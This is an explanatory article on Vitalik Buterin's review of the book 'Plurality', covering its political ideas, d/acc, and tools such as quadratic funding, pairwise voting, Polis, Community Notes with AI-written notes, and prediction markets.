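# Vitalik Buterin's review of "Plurality": collaborative technology, AI and defensive accelerationism

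## What did Buterin review, and what do "Plurality" and "d/acc" mean?

*Plurality: The Future of Collaborative Technology and Democracy* is a 2024 book about using digital technology to help people from different social groups work together. The economist E. Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first Digital Minister, wrote it with dozens of collaborators. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a long review, *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, on his website on 21 August 2024. He also has his own programme, called d/acc, which aims to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and spread power instead of concentrating it.

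### The people, the book and the reviewer's stake

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without a central owner. Fortune (2023) described Ethereum as the second most valuable blockchain and noted that Buterin created it at 19. People who depend on such a system still have to pay for its shared software and agree on changes to its rules, so Buterin has had to think about voting and public funding as well as money. He recalls that he began by hoping to find a provably optimal method of governance, but five years later he had worked out why none can exist.

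Weyl's earlier book, *Radical Markets*, written with Eric Posner, used ideas from market economics to redesign property and voting. He now leads research at Microsoft's Plural Technology Collaboratory. The group's page, *Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory*, describes *Plurality* as the first fully open-source and democratically governed book. Tang was a minister from 2016 to 2024 and, according to the speaker notes for New America's *How Technology Can Reinvigorate Democracy*, led the government's work on online platforms for public participation.

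The collaborators worked publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store and revise shared code. Weyl and Tang explain on the home page of *Plurality* that they placed the text in the public domain and that volunteers have translated it into more than a dozen languages. In *About the Authors*, Weyl and Tang credit the wider community with "doing most of the total work".

Buterin was one of those contributors. He supplied an example from physics, which the authors accepted, and wrote an endorsement praising the book's "compelling view of a way forward". He, Weyl and the economist Zoe Hitzig invented quadratic funding, a way of subsidising public goods that the book promotes. He opens the review by thanking both authors for discussion. As a sympathetic insider, he is a good guide to what Weyl and Tang mean, but his praise is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be, and his objections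 are perhaps stronger evidence.

Buterin approaches the book from the cryptocurrency world, whereas Weyl usually starts from the quarrel between Silicon Valley and the political centre-left. People in cryptocurrency built tools for escaping authority, then found that what they had built needed governing. Buterin asks what people who see themselves as defenders of freedom should defend now that public goods matter more, and on a larger scale, than they used to.

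### What Plurality means

Two years before the book came out, Weyl (2022) defined pluralism in *Why I Am a Pluralist* as a social philosophy that acknowledges and encourages "the flourishing of and cooperation between a diversity of sociocultural groups/systems". On institutions, he argues that groups matter in themselves, not only as a means of serving their members' interests, and that no single group, including the nation, is central. On knowledge, he argues that people cannot identify the best social order through any single rational scheme, so a society needs many traditions of thought that overlap and collaborate.

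This definition is broad enough to include positions that Weyl wants to exclude, so he adds conditions. The set of groups must be able to change, which many religious and conservative pluralists would resist. Groups must answer to their members, which they did not do under fascist corporatism. They should also work towards common goals, which separates Weyl from relativists.

The book turns this philosophy into a technical programme. In *What is ⿻?*, Weyl and Tang define Plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference" and pair it with the Mandarin word *shuwei*, which means "digital" and, when applied to people, "plural".

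Buterin quotes Weyl's sentence and then expands it into four parts:

- A political diagnosis, "Glen's megapolitics". The world is stuck in a narrow corridor between conflict and centralisation, and needs a much more capable digital democracy as an alternative to both.
- A general outlook, "Plurality the vibe". People should understand the world through a patchwork of models, stretch none of them beyond its proper range, and take the connections between individuals seriously.
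- A body of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules that lead people with their own aims to a good collective result. Here the rules take account of connections between people as well as of the people themselves.
- Tang's practical experience in Taiwan.

The example that Buterin contributed to the book illustrates the second part. Three bodies that attract one another by gravity move too chaotically for simple mathematics to predict, but engineers can work with trillions of particles because temperature and pressure summarise them well enough. Weyl and Tang want social scientists to choose their models in the same way, because a coarse model can succeed where an exact one is hopeless.

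Buterin quotes Tang on a Taiwanese method called "fork and merge". Civic hackers used open data to build shadow versions of government websites, which visitors could reach by changing the letter "o" in the address to a zero. There, anyone could discuss an item in the budget. Some of these versions became so popular that ministries adopted the code for the official sites. Buterin contrasts this with *The Network State*, in which the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes that people found new communities and institutions. The Taiwanese volunteers also left the official system, but only briefly, and brought their improvements back.

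### Simmel's idea: a person as a meeting point of groups

In *Connected Society*, Weyl and Tang draw their emphasis on connections from Georg Simmel, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century. Simmel argued that individuality grows out of membership in groups. In a small, isolated society, people spend most of their lives among the same kin, and that circle largely defines them. In a city, a person works with one circle, worships with another, campaigns with a third and supports a football team with a fourth. The more circles a person belongs to, the less likely it is that anyone else belongs to exactly the same ones. Simmel disagreed both with individualists, who treated separate persons as the basic unit of society, and with collectivists, who started from society as a whole.

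These circles only partly overlap. In *Living in a ⿻ World*, Weyl and Tang give the example of Catholicism and the United States. About 23% of Americans are Catholic, and about 6% of the world's Catholics live in the United States.

Most modern institutions take little account of this. One person, one vote treats citizens as interchangeable, and a passport ties each of them directly to the state. Private property usually has a single owner. Weyl and Tang grant that such simple forms had great advantages, since they let strangers deal with one another on a large scale. But they don't reflect how people create value. Their example is land in the San Francisco Bay Area, where homeowners had the luck to see an industry grow up around them. Local universities, the state of California, federal research money and a worldwide software business all helped to raise the price, and none of them has a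 clear claim to the whole increase.

Simmel's account of how people come to be who they are does not by itself settle how many votes or how much land anyone should have. Buterin offers a more practical reason for counting connections. Economists often design rules on the assumption that people choose independently, and these rules fail when people coordinate outside them. He cites the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidding honestly is the best strategy. If two bidders value a painting at $100 and $90 and everyone else values it at $50, honest bids produce a price of $90. But if the top two agree that one of them will stay away, the price falls to $50. An auctioneer who looks only at individual bids cannot see this deal. Buterin concludes that designers should build connections into the rules from the start.

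### Three ideologies and the failure in each rival

Weyl and Tang contrast Plurality with two rival visions of the future, Technocracy and Libertarianism. In *A Widening Gulf*, they adapt these names from the computer game *Civilization VI*, whose players choose among Synthetic Technocracy, Corporate Libertarianism and Digital Democracy. Plurality is their version of Digital Democracy.

Technocracy is Weyl and Tang's picture of a society run by AI. In it, machines make goods so cheap that scarcity could end. The gains may go to the few who control the machines, so the state shares them out, usually through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Weyl and Tang also include the fear of AI escaping human control, because it leads to calls for strong and often central control over who may use the technology. They name OpenAI, its co-founder Sam Altman, the AI laboratory DeepMind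 and the Chinese government's AI plan as representatives of this vision. Buterin summarizes it as an AI and a small human elite producing abundance for everybody, while everyone else's political views matter little.

The book uses "Libertarianism" to mean the cryptocurrency world's vision, in which cryptography and computer networks take over the work of politics and leave individuals free to trade. Buterin describes a society of secure property, free contract and "great founder" entrepreneurs, where the main protection against abuse is the right to leave. Supporters of Plurality would instead use the internet to gather the preferences of very many people in much more detail than an election can. Weyl cites e-government in Estonia and Taiwan as early real-life examples.

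Weyl thinks Libertarianism risks a failure of coordination that ends in conflict, while Technocracy risks centralisation and authoritarian rule. "Old-world democracy", in his view, may stagnate until the other two outcompete it. He thinks only Plurality can avoid all three dangers. The "narrow corridor" in Buterin's first part comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who used the term for the space between social collapse and authoritarianism in which free societies survive.

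Weyl and Tang trace both rival views, technocracy and libertarianism, to one mistake they call "monist atomism," the belief that universal laws acting on basic units explain the world. Applied to society, this belief leaves only individuals and a single whole. Technocrats hope for a unified planner with "unbiased" answers, so they hide or erase the differences between groups. Libertarians begin with the sovereign individual and regard democracy as a sign that a system has failed to align its members.

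These descriptions come from an opponent, and the authors concede that they can look like caricatures. The comparison is also lopsided because it includes no characteristic failure for Plurality.

### What the book says about investment in AI

Part of the case against Technocracy concerns funding. Weyl and Tang write that over the decade before the book, venture capital in high technology went overwhelmingly to AI and "web3", the family of products based on blockchains, while public spending on research fell as a share of national income in most developed democracies. They add that democratic governments played almost no role in the breakthroughs behind foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include OpenAI's GPT series. They cite Altman and Elon Musk's recollection that OpenAI first sought government money and turned to private investors only after repeated refusals.

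Weyl and Tang argue that this resulted from earlier choices by public research funders, not from the natural course of technology. Those funders moved away from the kind of work that produced the personal computer and the internet and towards AI and cryptography, and private investors followed. This argument is in slight tension with the complaint that governments were absent, but the two are consistent if public funders set the direction long ago and private investors then funded the work.

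Weyl and Tang cite the 1980s as evidence that societies can choose differently. Commentators then expected an AI revolution, but the decade's defining technology was the personal computer, which added to human creativity instead of replacing it. Weyl and Tang connect the later turn towards automation with slower productivity growth and rising inequality. They rely on Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that in recent decades automation displaced workers slightly faster than before, while the creation of new work for them fell sharply. Weyl and Tang want to redirect public investment, research agendas and private development towards technology that strengthens democracy. Their chart of AI investment stops before most of the spending that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Buterin's review leaves out the whole argument about investment.

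### What d/acc means

Buterin set out his own position in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), published in November 2023, nine months before the review. He was replying, with warm but qualified agreement, to a "techno-optimist manifesto" in praise of technology and markets that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published in October. Buterin contrasts three views of the future. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. He himself sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

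He answers the opponents by pointing to life expectancy, which rose so much over the last century that even the world wars show up only as dips. A decade of delay would therefore do enormous harm. He disagrees with the accelerationists, above all the "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) movement, about the direction technology should take. He shares their impatience with slow approval of drugs and vaccines, but he does not believe that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. He is also troubled by enthusiasm for military technology, because it rests on the assumption that the strongest power will be on the right side now and in the future. And he thinks AI calls for unusual care because it is a new kind of mind that could overtake the human one.

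Buterin also distrusts plans for safety that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He wrote days after OpenAI's board had tried to dismiss Altman without explaining why, and he took the episode as a warning. His alternative is d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for "defense, decentralization, democracy and differential". "Differential" refers to an older proposal by effective altruist writers to advance protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

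Buterin's argument for linking defence to democracy starts with geography. Switzerland gives great power to its cantons and to referendums, and its mountains helped it survive among stronger neighbours. The open Eurasian steppe gave its peoples no such protection, and Buterin calls it the opposite of a governance utopia. He reasons that technology can provide some of the protection that mountains do.

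He sorts defensive technology into four fields. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, since he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defence covers clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and fast, open-source vaccines. The other two fields concern computers and communication, and Buterin separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence, such as better cryptography, deals with attacks like theft from a digital wallet, where everyone agrees. People may not agree when a social media post is misleading, which is a problem for information defence. Here he recommends Community Notes, which adds readers' corrections to posts on X (formerly Twitter), and prediction markets, where the prices of bets on future events serve as estimates of probability. He admits that some technologies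 will be hard to classify, such as nuclear physics, which is used in both weapons and power stations.

Thirteen months later, Buterin (2025) defended the combination in *d/acc* by explaining what would go wrong without each element. Without the emphasis on defence, decentralised technology leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. Without decentralisation, the authority in charge of safety may itself be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, people forgo the benefits of progress, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

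In the review of *Plurality*, however, Buterin names d/acc only once, in a remark about software that warns phone users of scam calls. He mentions AI only in passing, saying that it helps fraudsters, that it does the planning in Technocracy, and that AI safety has become the main cause of prominent effective altruists. He never explains how Plurality and d/acc fit together, so the connection has to come largely from his other essays and the book itself.

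## How do the voting, funding and discussion tools work?

Buterin points out that private deals can undermine quadratic funding, just as they can undermine a second-price auction. The book's voting and discussion tools have the same problem. A good tool has to distinguish agreement between strangers, which is informative, from agreement within a group whose members would have agreed anyway, which adds little.

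### Quadratic funding

A public good, such as free software or clean air, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so most people give too little. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a government or a philanthropist top up private gifts by a formula. If the contributors give c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

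and the matching fund pays the difference between this total and the gifts. A single donor of $100 attracts no subsidy, because squaring the root of 100 gives 100 again. But if 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, and $9,900 of that is subsidy.

The square roots are there to lead self-interested donors to fund a project by the right amount. Call their sum S. When someone who has given c dollars adds one more, the project's total rises by about S/√c dollars. A self-interested donor therefore stops giving when an extra dollar of project funding is worth only √c/S dollars to that donor. Across all donors, these values add up to exactly 1, so the last dollar the project receives is worth one dollar to the group, which is economists' condition for spending the right amount on a public good.

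This proof treats every donor as a separate decision-maker. Suppose two people invent a fake project and split whatever it receives. If each puts in $100, the project gets (10 + 10)² = $400, for a joint profit of $200. In his forum post *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin shows that two colluders who each put in M dollars draw a subsidy of 2M, so they can take any amount by raising M. Fixing the matching budget doesn't protect honest projects much, because the colluders can still take nearly all of it.

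Coordination of this kind can also be innocent, as when two members of a family care about each other's welfare. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) studied a crowdfunding platform that had used quadratic funding, and traced its problems to a model of people "as isolated and selfish". They propose a replacement that accounts for connections between donors.

Buterin's own fix starts by expanding the square, which splits the subsidy into one piece for every pair of donors, equal to twice the product of the square roots of their donations. He multiplies each piece by M/(M + T), where M is now a number that the operator chooses and T measures how much the two people give to the same projects. Two strangers who overlap on one small project keep most of their piece, while a pair who overlap heavily lose most of theirs. With M set at $10, the colluders who each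 put in $100 get about $18 between them instead of $200, and they can't get more than $20 however much they give.

A commenter on the post objected that this would also penalise sincere people who support every climate project. Buterin conceded that his formula is harder on strong, genuine preferences than ordinary quadratic funding. He defended the penalty by arguing that close-knit groups can already use social pressure or taxes to cooperate, so they need less help from the fund. This argument is good for a village or a nation, but weaker for people scattered around the world who share a concern and have no such means. Buterin expects climate projects to do well regardless, because their supporters come from very different backgrounds.

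### The square-root rule for voting

Blocs cause similar trouble in elections. Plurality's *⿻ Voting* bases its answer on an observation by the statistician Lionel Penrose. If 10,000 people each vote yes or no independently and at random, most of the votes cancel out. The gap between the two sides is typically about 100 votes, because it grows only with the square root of the number of voters. Someone who casts 100 votes the same way therefore has about as much influence as the whole crowd.

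A coordinated bloc of N people has far more than its share of power if it gets N votes, and about the right amount if it gets √N. Under this principle, which Weyl and Tang call degressive proportionality, a bloc four times the size gets twice the votes. They compare it to a noisy room, where a listener can follow one nearby voice even though the other voices are louder in total, because the others blur together.

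The European Union approximates the square-root rule in parts of its governance. Buterin adds the example of federal systems in which one chamber allocates seats by population and the other gives every state equal seats, so a big state's power falls between an equal share and a share proportional to its population. Quadratic voting applies the same square root to individuals. Each voter has a budget of credits to spread over many issues, and spending nine credits on one issue gives three votes, so people can show how much they care without one enthusiast dominating. Legislators in Colorado have used it to rank spending.

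The coin-tossing picture no longer holds, however, if voters share even a slight lean. With a 51 to 49 split, 10,000 voters produce a gap of 200, and the gap grows in proportion to their number instead of its square root. Weyl and Tang warn that their rules are optimal only when each bloc is perfectly united and has no connection with any other. They would prefer a discount that varies with how closely voters are linked. One version would analyze the votes statistically to find the few underlying factors that lead people to vote alike, then treat those factors as the real voters.

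Somebody still has to work out who is linked to whom. Buterin points out that blocs have posed as crowds of independent people for centuries. If an algorithm measured connections by reading people's Twitter posts, people would write posts that made them look unconnected, and might run bots to do it.

### Pairwise voting

Buterin proposes using the votes as the evidence. People vote on several issues at once, and each pair of voters, rather than each voter, gets one vote. That vote is split equally among the issues on which the two agree.

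In his example, five people vote and Yes wins issue C by three to two. The ballots below are reconstructed to fit the fractions he gives, so his own table may differ in detail.

| Voter | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C | Issue D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Charlie | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| David | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Eve | No | Yes | No | No |

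Alice and Bob agree on all four issues, so their pair gives a quarter of a vote to Yes on C. Charlie agrees with each of them on three issues, so those two pairs give a third of a vote each. The total for Yes is 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12. David and Eve agree only on C, so their pair gives a full vote to No, which wins 1 to 11/12.

The example makes the method look more effective than it is, because David and Eve are opposites. Two unconnected voters would agree on about half of all yes/no questions by chance. A simple calculation, which is not in Buterin's review, shows how much this matters. If there are 100 issues, two independent voters who agree on one of them will agree on about 50 altogether, so their pair gives that issue 1/50 of a vote. Two members of an identical bloc agree on all 100, so their pair gives it 1/100. The bloc's pair still counts about half as much as the independent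 pair, however many issues there are.

Suppose 60 identical voters face 40 independent ones who all oppose them on an issue. The 60 form 1,770 pairs, worth 17.7 votes, and the 40 form 780 pairs, worth 15.6, so the bloc wins. In a large electorate, such a bloc needs roughly 59% of the voters to win, compared with just over 50% under majority rule. The square-root rule would count the 60 as about 8, and they would lose heavily. Pairwise voting gives a large and varied minority some protection, but far less than the principle that inspired it.

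A dishonest bloc could probably escape even this discount. Buterin expects that someone who controls 100 accounts will make them all vote alike, because that best serves their aims, and will therefore get the lowest weight. But an owner who cares about only one issue could have the accounts vote at random on everything else, so that they look like strangers who happened to agree once.

Buterin acknowledges that in the funding version of the pairwise design, the amount an attacker can extract grows with the square of the number of accounts, when it should grow only in proportion to that number. *Pairwise coordination subsidies* puts the limit for k accounts at k(k − 1)M. If M is $10, ten accounts could extract up to $900 and a hundred accounts up to $99,000. Buterin calls the search for a better mechanism an open research problem.

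### Identity from many vouchers

The faster an attacker's gains grow with each extra account, the more it matters whether one person can open many of them. In passages that Buterin quotes, Weyl and Tang object to preventing this by scanning people's bodies. They argue that an operator who checks the scan at every use can track people through all their dealings. If the operator checks it only at enrolment, as the eye-scanning project Worldcoin does, people can sell their accounts and thieves can steal them. AI combined with better printing might also make it possible to fake an eye, and then the whole system would fail at once.

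"Plurality" favors combining many sources that can each vouch for part of a person's identity. Old friends, a school, a doctor and a government office can each confirm someone's age because they already know it from ordinary dealings with that person. A corrupt source harms only the people who rely on it.

Buterin finds this easy to apply to account recovery, where each user decides whom to trust. Voting is harder because the whole community has to agree on who its members are. He suggests giving each account voting power in proportion to a score based on several kinds of evidence, rather than making a yes-or-no decision about whether it belongs to a person. His pairwise funding design could work the same way, with smaller subsidies for accounts whose owners have proved less about themselves.

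### Polis

As a rule of thumb from his experience, Buterin attributes about 20% of the success of governance to formal rules and the other 80% to the conversation before a decision. This is why he and the book spend time on software for discussion.

Polis, an open-source program, collects short statements about an issue from participants. As Weyl and Tang describe in Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation*, people can vote these statements up or down but cannot reply to them. The software groups participants who vote alike, then displays the statements that best represent each group and those with support across all groups. Participants can then write new statements, and some will try to find wording that the other groups can accept. Participants have an incentive to persuade opponents, whereas a social media feed that rewards attention often encourages people to provoke them.

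In Taiwan, organisers used Polis in consultations on proposed laws, including rules for ride-hailing services after Uber's arrival caused a public dispute. Members of the Ethereum community have also experimented with it. Polis maps participants' opinions, but someone with authority still has to write rules based on them.

### Community Notes

Community Notes uses a similar idea, usually called bridging, on a much larger scale. Contributors on X propose notes, and other contributors rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

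Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set out the calculation. The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum of four terms:

- the average tendency of all raters to call notes helpful;
- the generosity of this particular rater;
- the helpfulness of the note;
- the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint.

It then finds the values that best fit all the ratings. If the left likes a note and the right dislikes it, the viewpoint term explains the ratings, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. The score is higher when both sides like the note, because the viewpoint term would raise one side's ratings and lower the other's, and so can't explain the agreement. X's basic rule publishes a note when its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm places everyone on one line, which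 in practice runs from left to right. Weyl and Tang want to map many overlapping communities instead, and to use bridging to choose what people see in their feeds.

Notes reduce sharing, but they tend to arrive late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. They compared each noted post with a blend of other posts that had spread in the same way before the note appeared, but whose own proposed notes were never published. Notes reduced reposts by 46.1% after they appeared, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life, because so much of the sharing had already happened. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for the notes that X published up to January 2025, which were only 8.3% of all notes submitted.

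Truong and colleagues also ran X's open-source code on simulated raters. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm missed 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on the real platform, it missed more than 40%, even with honest raters. They also found that a dishonest minority of 5–20% could keep chosen notes from appearing. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) demonstrates the opposite weakness, that coordinated groups can fake agreement across viewpoints in the core algorithm. This result helped to motivate countermeasures at X. It is the same problem Buterin foresaw for voting, found here in a system that already serves hundreds of millions of people.

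### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes. People and AI models both write notes, but only people rate them, as described in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). An AI writer must pass quality checks before contributors see its notes, and the number it can submit each day depends on how contributors rate them.

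Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one such writer and ran it for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes roughly ten percentage points higher. The advantage was only about one point among right-leaning raters, so the improvement was uneven across the political divide that bridging is meant to cross. Raters thought the AI notes were better sourced and less biased, but more often unnecessary, partly because the program took jokes literally.

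Even so, X published only 13.07% of these AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute much of this gap to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

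However, a broader think-tank study, R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found that X published 18.0% of 31,464 AI notes and 8.9% of human notes in the seven months to March 2026. But humans can write about any post, while AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. In Li and Bakker's sample, which was drawn from such posts, X also published 18% of human notes. The choice of posts may therefore explain much of the gap.

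*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI program from the team that runs Community Notes. The program predicts which posts are likely to earn a published note, drafts several versions, discards weak ones and withdraws notes that start to collect poor ratings. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of all published notes while using only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes published each day, by humans and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. These are a company's figures for its own product, and the comparison over time has no control group. Still, the saving in ratings is large, and a shortage of ratings was the system's main bottleneck.

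It is less clear whether AI is adding to human work or displacing it. Miller and colleagues report that 42% of the posts with a published note had no human proposal. They take this as a sign that contributors saw the AI note and were satisfied, but people may also stop writing notes when a program always writes one first. R Street found that the monthly number of human notes held roughly steady until at least March 2026. Some contributors dislike the change, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) includes a separate category for suggestions that reject AI-written notes outright.

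The other worry is that a few AI programs write a large share of the notes. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human raters from both sides can still block their notes but cannot approve a correction that nobody has drafted, so the operators of a few programs now have a large say in which posts receive one. The Community Writer also learns from past ratings, and its designers tune it to produce notes that raters will approve. Approval across political lines is good evidence that a note is fair, but raters would also approve a note that repeats a false belief both sides share.

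## Where does Buterin agree with the book, and where does he differ?

Buterin accepts most of Weyl and Tang's starting points, but he states four reservations in his review. One is that he finds no notion of better and worse ideas in the book, which is a broader concern than shared false beliefs.

### What he accepts

Buterin agrees that no single model explains society, and his best example is conversation. Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler point out in *The Elephant in the Brain* that the usual complaint is that people talk too much and listen too little. If conversation were a trade in information, people would instead guard what they know and share it only in exchange for something. Buterin thinks biology is a better guide than economics to how claims spread online, as the word "viral" suggests.

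He also agrees that connections matter as much as individuals, a view he reached through his work on collusion and his life as a self-described nomad. He notes that two thirds of global inequality lies between countries and that many digital public goods belong to no particular nation. Because people's communities no longer fit neatly inside one another, he likes the Japanese author Ken Suzuki's idea that membership should come in degrees, with matching benefits and duties.

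His third point of agreement concerns political movements. Buterin thinks large groups have to gather around principles, a task or a leader. Many movements that have succeeded since the early 2010s chose a task, such as legalising more housing or slowing ageing. But a task ends, and the goodwill around it fades. Leaders and principles can both keep producing new tasks, but principles last longer and suit larger groups. He therefore admires Plurality as an attempt to "reinvent liberalism".

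A case from Japan gives this some support. In a conversation published on archive.tw (2025), Tang says that Takahiro Anno, a science-fiction writer and AI engineer, read the book and ran for office. Anno won a seat in the upper house of parliament, and his new party took more than 2% of the national vote on a platform that Tang says was essentially the book's. It is unclear from the result whether the principles or the candidate attracted those voters.

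### Merging back or moving out

Buterin's fourth point of agreement is that people who improve on an institution should try to bring the improvement back into it. *Starting from Zero*, by PDIS, the government office that Tang founded, recounts how the Taiwanese practice of "fork and merge" began with an irritating 2012 government advertisement that urged people to stop wasting time deliberating about policy and get things done. Four programmers responded by building the site for discussing the budget, and their project grew into g0v, the community behind the shadow websites. In another conversation on archive.tw (2025), Tang explains that forking the government means steering it in a different direction, "always with the hope to merge it back".

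Merging requires a government that wants the improvement. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* describes two platforms. Volunteers ran the first, vTaiwan, which held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, and Weyl and Tang report that 80% of these led to legislative action. But officials had no duty to respond, the work exhausted volunteers, and participation fell when the pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings. On Join, the government's own platform, officials must answer any proposal with enough support, and about 11,000 people still visit the site each day. A case study from the European Democracy Hub also describes Taiwan's civic technology as moving from opposition into official institutions.

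Srinivasan wants new communities to grow in a protected space instead. Buterin illustrates the difference with lab-grown meat, which Florida banned in 2024. Srinivasan would ask how to give people who eat it one city and people who eat traditional meat another, whereas Weyl and Tang would ask how a single society can protect both choices while everyone keeps cooperating on everything else.

Simmel's account of identity favours the second question. Someone who eats laboratory-grown meat also has a job, a family and perhaps a religion, and cannot move to a different city for each. Buterin similarly writes that Plurality lets each person belong to several tribes at once.

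But separate communities can address an objection that a shared society cannot easily meet, which Buterin attributes to the writer Roko Mijic. The objection is that once a society permits something new, it reorganises around it, making life harder for people who want no part of it. With digital payment, for example, even Sweden's central bank worries about whether people can still use cash. Buterin doesn't reject Srinivasan's plan, and he thinks such communities could use Plurality's tools to govern themselves less dictatorially and to cooperate with one another and with the places that host them.

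### How much to hope for

In Plurality's *From ⿻ to Reality*, Weyl and Tang list what their methods could achieve within ten years. They believe that changes in the workplace could raise economic output by 10% and add a percentage point to the growth rate, and that changes in health could extend life by two decades.

Buterin calls these very good outcomes, and ambitious ones for a decade, but he wants much more from technology. He quotes his own comparison of two museums of the future. The one in Tokyo offered blind visitors guide robots and Braille business cards, but he had hoped to see a way to restore sight. He wants a future "10000x better than the present" and is not satisfied with one 1.2 times better, with 84 comfortable years of life instead of 70.

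The comparison is a little unfair, because Buterin compares targets for one decade with a hope that has no date. Twenty extra years of life is also more than the fourteen he dismisses. An extra percentage point of growth, sustained for a century, would make a society more than two and a half times as rich as it would otherwise be.

Buterin's difference with the book over pace is harder to resolve. Weyl and Tang distrust "blitzscaling", in which start-ups use venture capital to sign up users as fast as possible. They would rather communities try tools on themselves, deal with harms as they appear and pass on what they learn. As a rule of thumb, they suggest test communities of about 100,000 people. That is the square root of ten billion, so the world would contain as many such communities as each community contains people. They fear that a powerful tool confined to one group gives that group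 an advantage over everyone else and can set off an arms race.

Buterin argues that radical technology would make Plurality more useful. His example is cooling the planet by 1 to 4°C by spraying the right salts into the air. He thinks the science is far too immature to rely on, but if it matured, somebody would have to decide whether to use it. At present he can imagine only a few powerful countries deciding for everybody. Plurality suggests shared ownership instead, perhaps including bodies that represent nature or future generations, and it supplies some of the theory needed to write down such arrangements. He also argues that Plurality's funding and property rules could keep very fast growth from making one group dominant.

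This is a good answer to the charge that Plurality has nothing to offer a radical future, but it leaves open whether institutions could spread in time if they move from one community of 100,000 people to the next.

### Better and worse ideas

Some liberals value democracy but want to give an elite more influence within it. Buterin cites Garett Jones, whose *10% Less Democracy* recommends longer terms of office and more appointed officials. Others defend professional expertise on similar grounds. Buterin shares their concern for quality but would rather find an open process in which good ideas win, and proposes prediction markets.

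A typical contract in such a market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 3 cents, bettors collectively put the chance at about 3%. Anyone who is sure the event will happen can buy at 3 cents and expect a dollar. When Elon Musk declared that civil war in Britain was "inevitable", bettors on the Polymarket exchange gave it a 3% chance. Buterin thought even that was far too high and bet against it. People who are often wrong lose money and, as a result, influence on the price, so nobody has to decide in advance who the experts are.

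These markets are open to all kinds of people, but they are not Plural in Weyl and Tang's sense, because the price responds only to money. A million dollars bet by one person moves the price as much as a million dollars bet by a million unconnected people, although the crowd's bets reflect far more independent judgement.

As remedies, Buterin suggests that an operator could give every person a subsidy to bet with and forbid them to let anyone else place the bets. He mentions but does not set out mathematical arguments that this could draw out more of what participants know. The subsidy would probably let a well-informed person with no savings move the price. Without the ban, a rich trader could buy up the subsidies, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Fake accounts would also collect subsidies, which brings back the problem of proving who is a separate person.

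His other remedy is to run a Polis-style discussion alongside the market so that people can explain their reasons. Participants could prove their betting record with a credential they cannot sell, and those with better records would have more say. He would also use markets in retroactive funding, which rewards public goods after they prove useful. Investors would pay the early costs and bet on which projects will earn a reward, with subsidies to widen participation. A form of quadratic voting would decide the rewards.

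His complaint about the book is somewhat overstated. In the chapter on deliberation, Plurality describes the helpfulness score in Community Notes as an estimate of "objective quality". In the chapter on voting, it discusses Hanson's proposal to combine votes with prediction markets, and adds that the book's own contributors could vote on a decision while predicting the result of the vote, and be rewarded for predicting correctly. But Community Notes and the contributors' voting both measure opinion. Community Notes infers quality from ratings, and a contributor who predicts a vote correctly has understood the other contributors, who may all be mistaken.

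Weyl gave a stronger answer two years before the review, starting from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% if they all copy the same source. The theorem therefore supports giving weight to independence. Weyl and Tang cite similar evidence from science, where separate teams using varied methods tend to produce more reliable results than teams that keep collaborating.

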